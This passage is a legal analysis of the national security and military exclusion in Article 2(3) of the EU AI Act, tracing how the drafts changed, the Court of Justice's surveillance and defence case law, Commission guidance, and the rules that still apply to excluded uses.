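| Commission, April 2021 | Act applies | Act probably applies | Act applies unless Article 4(2) TEU prevents it | Act applies |
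| Council, December 2022 | Act applies | Outside the Act | Outside the Act | Act applies |
| Presidency, 24 November 2023 | Act applies | Outside the Act | Depends on the limits of national competence | Act applies, with a possible argument from public security |
| Final text, 2024 | Act applies | Outside the Act | Outside the Act | Act applies |

Under the Commission's text, which the Parliament kept, the army cannot be sure that its use of the system is excluded. The company did not develop the system exclusively for military purposes, and its customers do not use it exclusively for those purposes either. The army could reply that its own use is exclusively military, but the exclusion refers to systems, not individual uses. The text contains no exclusion for the intelligence service, which would have to rely on Article 4(2) TEU.

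The Council's 2022 wording avoids both problems by making the exclusion depend on each use. The November 2023 draft keeps this approach for the army but drops it for the intelligence service. The final text restores it for the intelligence service, provided that the use is exclusively for national security.

The company sells to the police, so it must make the system comply under all four texts. Recital 24 allows security bodies to use a compliant product outside the Act, so the company can sell the same version to everyone. Vogiatzoglou's conclusion that suppliers serving both markets will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies and one that does not, therefore seems too strong. The company would need a second version only if a customer wanted something that the Act's requirements ruled out. It could then sell that version exclusively to the army and the intelligence service,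 and the Act would not apply to the sale.

The exclusion matters more for what the customers may do. The Act bans the use of AI to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, so the police may not build one. Under the final text, the ban does not apply to an intelligence service that builds such a database exclusively for national security, although other laws may still stop it. Under the November draft, the service would first have had to establish that the matter fell within national competence.

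If the service later lets the police search its database for ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies to that use. This may be hard to enforce, because an outside authority would first have to learn that the police had access.

### The 2026 amendments

In 2026 the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal to amend the Act as part of the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists the main changes as later deadlines for some obligations, a ban on "nudifier" apps and on AI-assisted creation of child sexual abuse material, and an end to overlapping rules for machinery. None of these changes affects who falls under Article 2(3), but under the new deadlines the obligations of the company in the example for high-risk uses such as biometric identification would apply only from 2 December 2027.

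## Whether the treaties required the exclusion

In 2021 several governments argued that the AI Act should exclude national security because the treaties leave it to the member states. Recital 24 makes the weaker claim that the exclusion is "justified". The Parliament had nothing to bargain over in 2023 if the treaties required the exclusion. If they only permitted it, the exclusion was a political choice, and if they forbade it, the Court of Justice could strike it down.

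The recital bases both exclusions on Article 4(2) TEU. For national security, it also cites operational needs and national rules. For military and defence AI, it also cites public international law and the CFSP's provisions on defence policy.

### The surveillance rulings of October 2020

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on surveillance laws in the United Kingdom, France and Belgium. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned a UK law that let ministers order telecoms companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk data about their customers' communications. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), which the Court joined with similar cases, concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to store such data. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said.

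The Court held that a state is not exempt from EU law merely because a measure serves national security. The UK, France and several other governments had argued that EU law did not apply, because Article 4(2) made national security their sole responsibility. The Court did accept that each state defines its own essential security interests and decides how to protect them.

The law in question was the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. It does not apply to the state's own security activities, but it regulates the companies that carry the communications. The Court held that if a state orders a company to keep or hand over data, the directive covers the company's handling of that data. If a state intercepts communications itself and places no duties on companies, the main legal limits are its own constitution and the European Convention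 on Human Rights (ECHR).

EU law still left room for security measures. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that states may not generally make companies keep or pass on everyone's data. But a state facing a serious threat to national security may order companies to keep the data for a limited time, subject to independent review.

The Court also defined national security as a state's overriding interest in protecting its core functions and the foundations of its society. This includes preventing and punishing acts, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. The Court distinguished such threats from the general risk of serious crime or disorder, which is a matter of public security. In later cases it held that road safety and the organisation of the courts are not matters of national security.

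Under these rulings, Article 4(2) did not oblige the EU to exempt every company that supplies or works for an intelligence service, so the broad version of the governments' argument fails. Sweden may have had these rulings in mind in 2021, when it doubted that the treaty alone would protect national measures.

The rulings leave open the narrower claim that the EU may not regulate what an intelligence service does with its own staff and software. The Court did not need to decide this because the directive already excluded such work. The claim is somewhat persuasive, since Article 114 TFEU is meant to make the internal market function, and a tool that a service builds for itself and never sells has little to do with that market. But even if the claim is right, the treaties required the Act to exclude only this work. A without-prejudice clause, like the one the Council considered in October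 2023, could have done that without also excluding private suppliers.

### Whether the exclusion conflicts with the rulings

In an article on Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou goes further and argues that Article 2(3) itself conflicts with the 2020 rulings. The Court distinguished between purely governmental activity and activity that involves private firms, but Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity". Vogiatzoglou treats the Court's case law as part of EU primary law, which includes the treaties and ranks above any regulation. On this view, the rulings override the exclusion where private companies are involved.

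Vogiatzoglou does not address the obvious objection that the Court's 2020 decision did not require every later EU law to cover private contractors. The Court was interpreting a directive that already covered telecoms companies, and it decided that a government could not remove them from the directive by invoking national security. A legislature that may choose whether to regulate AI at all can normally choose to regulate only some of it.

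The Court's reasoning supports this reply. In 2006 it held that airlines' transfers of passenger data to US authorities fell outside an older data protection directive, which excluded processing for public and state security in general terms. In 2020 it declined to apply that judgment to the ePrivacy Directive, because the older directive's exclusion did not distinguish between public and private bodies. The wording of Article 2(3) is closer to the older exclusion, so the Court would need a different reason to bring contractors under the AI Act.

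A stronger objection comes from *Test-Achats*, a 2011 case about insurers who charged men and women different premiums. The Court accepted that the EU legislature decides when to act on equal treatment, but held that once it acts, the law must pursue its aim coherently. It then struck down a permanent exemption for insurers. A critic could argue that the AI Act, which aims to protect fundamental rights, cannot coherently let an intelligence contractor do what it bans others from doing.

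The comparison with the insurance exemption is limited because that exemption allowed the discrimination that the directive was meant to end. Equal treatment of men and women is also a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which contains no right to the particular safeguards of the AI Act. Article 2(3) is therefore probably lawful, although the Court could still narrow it by reading "exclusively" and "national security" strictly, as Vogiatzoglou notes it has long read security exceptions.

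### Operational needs and national rules

The recital's other reasons for excluding national security are policy arguments. An intelligence service has good reason not to describe its systems in a public database or show them to a civilian inspector, but Article 346(1)(a) TFEU already lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure "contrary to the essential interests of its security". In 2021 Denmark asked for almost exactly this protection.

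The Act applies to the police, whose operational needs are similar to those of intelligence services, but relaxes some of their duties. For example, it lets them register high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Operational needs could justify similar relief for intelligence services, but they are a weaker reason for lifting every requirement, including the bans.

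The reference to national rules is hard to assess because the recital names none. Member states have laws on their intelligence services, but a law on wiretapping, for example, may not cover the accuracy of an AI system that analyses the recordings.

### Whether EU market law can cover military products

The central legal question for military and defence AI is whether the CFSP chapter excludes military products from ordinary EU law. The chapter bars legislative acts within the CFSP, but the AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, which the EU had already used for military goods.

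The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/43/EC* (2009) simplified the licences that companies need to move defence products between member states. It was based on Article 95 of the old EC Treaty, now Article 114 TFEU, and its stated aim was the proper functioning of the internal market. It left export policy to the member states.

Directive 2009/81/EC, adopted the same year, set rules for how governments buy military equipment and sensitive security goods. *Public procurement in the fields of defence and security*, a page on the EU legislation tracker Parltrack, lists Article 95 among the directive's three legal bases. The European Commission's *Guidance Note* says the directive covers computer hardware and software "specifically designed or adapted for military purposes". A contract for targeting software could therefore fall under an EU market law twelve years before the Commission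 proposed the AI Act.

Meershoek (2022), in *Why the EU Internal Market is Not the Correct Legal Basis*, argues that the procurement directive should not have rested on the EU's internal market powers. When a law could have several legal bases, the Court of Justice looks to its "centre of gravity", its main aim and content. Meershoek places the directive's centre of gravity in defence policy, because the directive was meant to strengthen Europe's arms industry and build military capabilities for the EU's common defence policy. Article 40 TEU protects the common foreign and security policy from the use of the EU's other powers. Open competition may also destroy arms industries that a state needs for its own security.

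*A constitutional perspective on EU arms controls* takes the opposite view in a related field, arguing that the EU should regulate arms exports partly through its trade powers. Governments also seem to have had few doubts in 2009, when the Council approved the procurement directive. According to Meershoek, only Portugal abstained and no state voted against it.

Meershoek's argument applies less strongly to the AI Act, which is mainly about civilian products. Covering an army's recruitment software as well would hardly have made defence the Act's main purpose. Detailed rules for autonomous weapons would have been much easier to challenge. The CFSP chapter therefore limits how far the EU can regulate warfare through internal market law, but it did not require the Act to exclude everything an army uses.

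### The treaties' own exception for arms

Article 346(1)(b) TFEU lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in connection with the production of or trade in "arms, munitions and war material". Those measures must not distort competition in products that are not intended for specifically military purposes. This exception would hardly be necessary if defence were already outside EU market law.

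For decades, many governments nonetheless read Article 346 as excluding the whole defence sector, according to the EUISS, the EU's institute for security studies. The Court rejected that reading in 1999, in a case about Spain's exemption of arms imports from value added tax. It held that the article covers only exceptional and clearly defined cases. In December 2009 it ruled against six countries that had not paid the EU customs duties on military imports, because a state cannot escape EU law simply by citing its security. The state must identify the interest at stake and show that the measure is necessary. Meershoek adds that governments keep wide discretion once they give proper reasons.

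Article 2(3) of the AI Act is much wider than the exception in Article 346. To rely on that exception for a purchase, a state must show that the equipment is meant for specifically military purposes and was designed or substantially modified for them. An ordinary staff-scheduling program would fail this test even if only soldiers used it. Under Article 2(3), the same program is outside the AI Act when an army uses it exclusively for defence, and nobody has to show that applying the Act would endanger security.

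That does not make Article 2(3) unlawful. Article 346 limits what a state may do when an EU law applies to it, while Article 2(3) sets the scope of the AI Act. EU legislators have written security exclusions into market laws before, although usually narrower ones than Article 2(3). The tax directive in the Spanish case exempted warships and military aircraft, and Spain lost because its national law extended the exemption to other arms. The procurement directive excludes contracts for intelligence activities.

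### A Slovenian soldier's working hours

In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the Court ruled on how Article 4(2) applies to the armed forces. The case, C-742/19, came from Slovenia, which had taken over the Council Presidency that month. B. K., a non-commissioned officer, had done continuous guard duty for seven days a month. The defence ministry paid him his normal salary for eight hours of each day and a stand-by allowance of 20% of basic salary for the rest. He claimed overtime pay, and Slovenia's supreme court asked whether the EU's Working Time Directive applied to soldiers.

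The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 131/21* (2021) summarises what Article 4(2) requires. The EU must respect states' essential functions, including defending territory and safeguarding national security. This does not place a state's decisions about organising its armed forces entirely outside EU law, but EU rules must not hinder those functions and must take account of the threats each country faces.

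The Court then divided military work by activity. As FRA's *CJEU Case C-742/19 / Judgment* (2021), a summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency, sets out, the directive does not apply to a soldier's security work in four situations:

- It takes place during initial or operational training, or an actual military operation.
- It is so particular that staff cannot work in rotation.
- It responds to exceptional events in which full compliance would endanger the community.
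- Applying the rules would inevitably harm actual military operations.

Administration, maintenance, repair and health care normally stay within the directive unless they form part of a military operation.

The AI Act could have made a similar division, covering software that ranks applicants for an army's office jobs and excluding systems that guide troops in combat. The ruling shows that Article 4(2) does not put armies as a whole beyond the reach of EU law. It does not show that the treaties required such a division, because the Court was interpreting a law on workers' health that already applied to the public sector.

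International law adds little to the case that an exclusion was necessary. The treaties require the EU to respect international law but do not prevent it from legislating in fields that international law also covers.

### How the Commission reads Article 2(3)

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* includes an official reading of the exclusion. The Commission approved the draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the Act's bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

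The Commission focuses on a system's purpose rather than its operator. For example, it concludes that the Act does not cover real-time face recognition run by a private operator that an intelligence agency has hired to gather intelligence. On mixed uses, the Commission follows recital 24 and adds only that a body must check a security system's compliance before using it for another purpose.

In some respects the Commission reads the exclusion narrowly. It adopts the Court's 2020 definition of national security. It also treats Europol, Frontex and other EU security agencies as subject to the Act, which fits Article 4(2), since that article protects the responsibilities of member states, not those of EU agencies. The only private operators the Commission mentions are those that a member state has entrusted with a task. It does not say whether a company acting for defence purposes on its own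 initiative would also qualify for the exclusion.

The Commission does not apply the Court's distinction between state activity and duties on private firms. It quotes *Privacy International* without the words "the mere fact that", which makes the ruling sound stricter than it was, yet it still treats the hired operator as exempt. It evidently regards Article 2(3) as a valid choice by the legislature. That is the reply to Vogiatzoglou's argument, but the Commission does not defend the choice.

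### The law that still applies

A system outside the AI Act may still be unlawful under other rules. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, and its directive on police data also exclude national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the 2020 rulings limit those exclusions to purely governmental activity, so EU data protection law applies whenever the data came from a private company or the police. The rulings clearly support this for a company's collection and handover of the data. They are less clear on whether that law also covers what an intelligence service does with the data afterwards.

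The face recognition databases that Article 2(3) exempts from the Act's ban are an example. A company that builds one for an intelligence service probably still needs a lawful ground under the GDPR to collect the images. If the service collects the images itself, it is probably bound only by national law and human rights treaties.

*La Quadrature du Net* also shows that data protection law can impose safeguards much like those in the AI Act. Under a French law, telecoms companies ran automated searches of their customers' data for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this only during a serious threat to national security. It required the search criteria to be reliable and non-discriminatory, and required a person to review each match before the authorities acted against anyone.

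The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which binds all EU member states, has no general exclusion for national security. A person whom an intelligence service wrongly flags can therefore bring a human rights claim, but usually only after learning of the surveillance, whereas the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would have applied before anyone used the system. The Council of Europe's separate convention on AI does not fill this gap because it also exempts national security activities, though it restates the human rights duties that states already have.

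The EU's Court may not hear a case on Article 2(3) for some time. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a review by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that a year after the Act's bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of them. The two-month period for asking the Court directly to annul the Act ended in 2024, so a challenge would most likely have to come through a national court. The person bringing it would first need to know that a security service, or its contractor, had used the AI system at issue.
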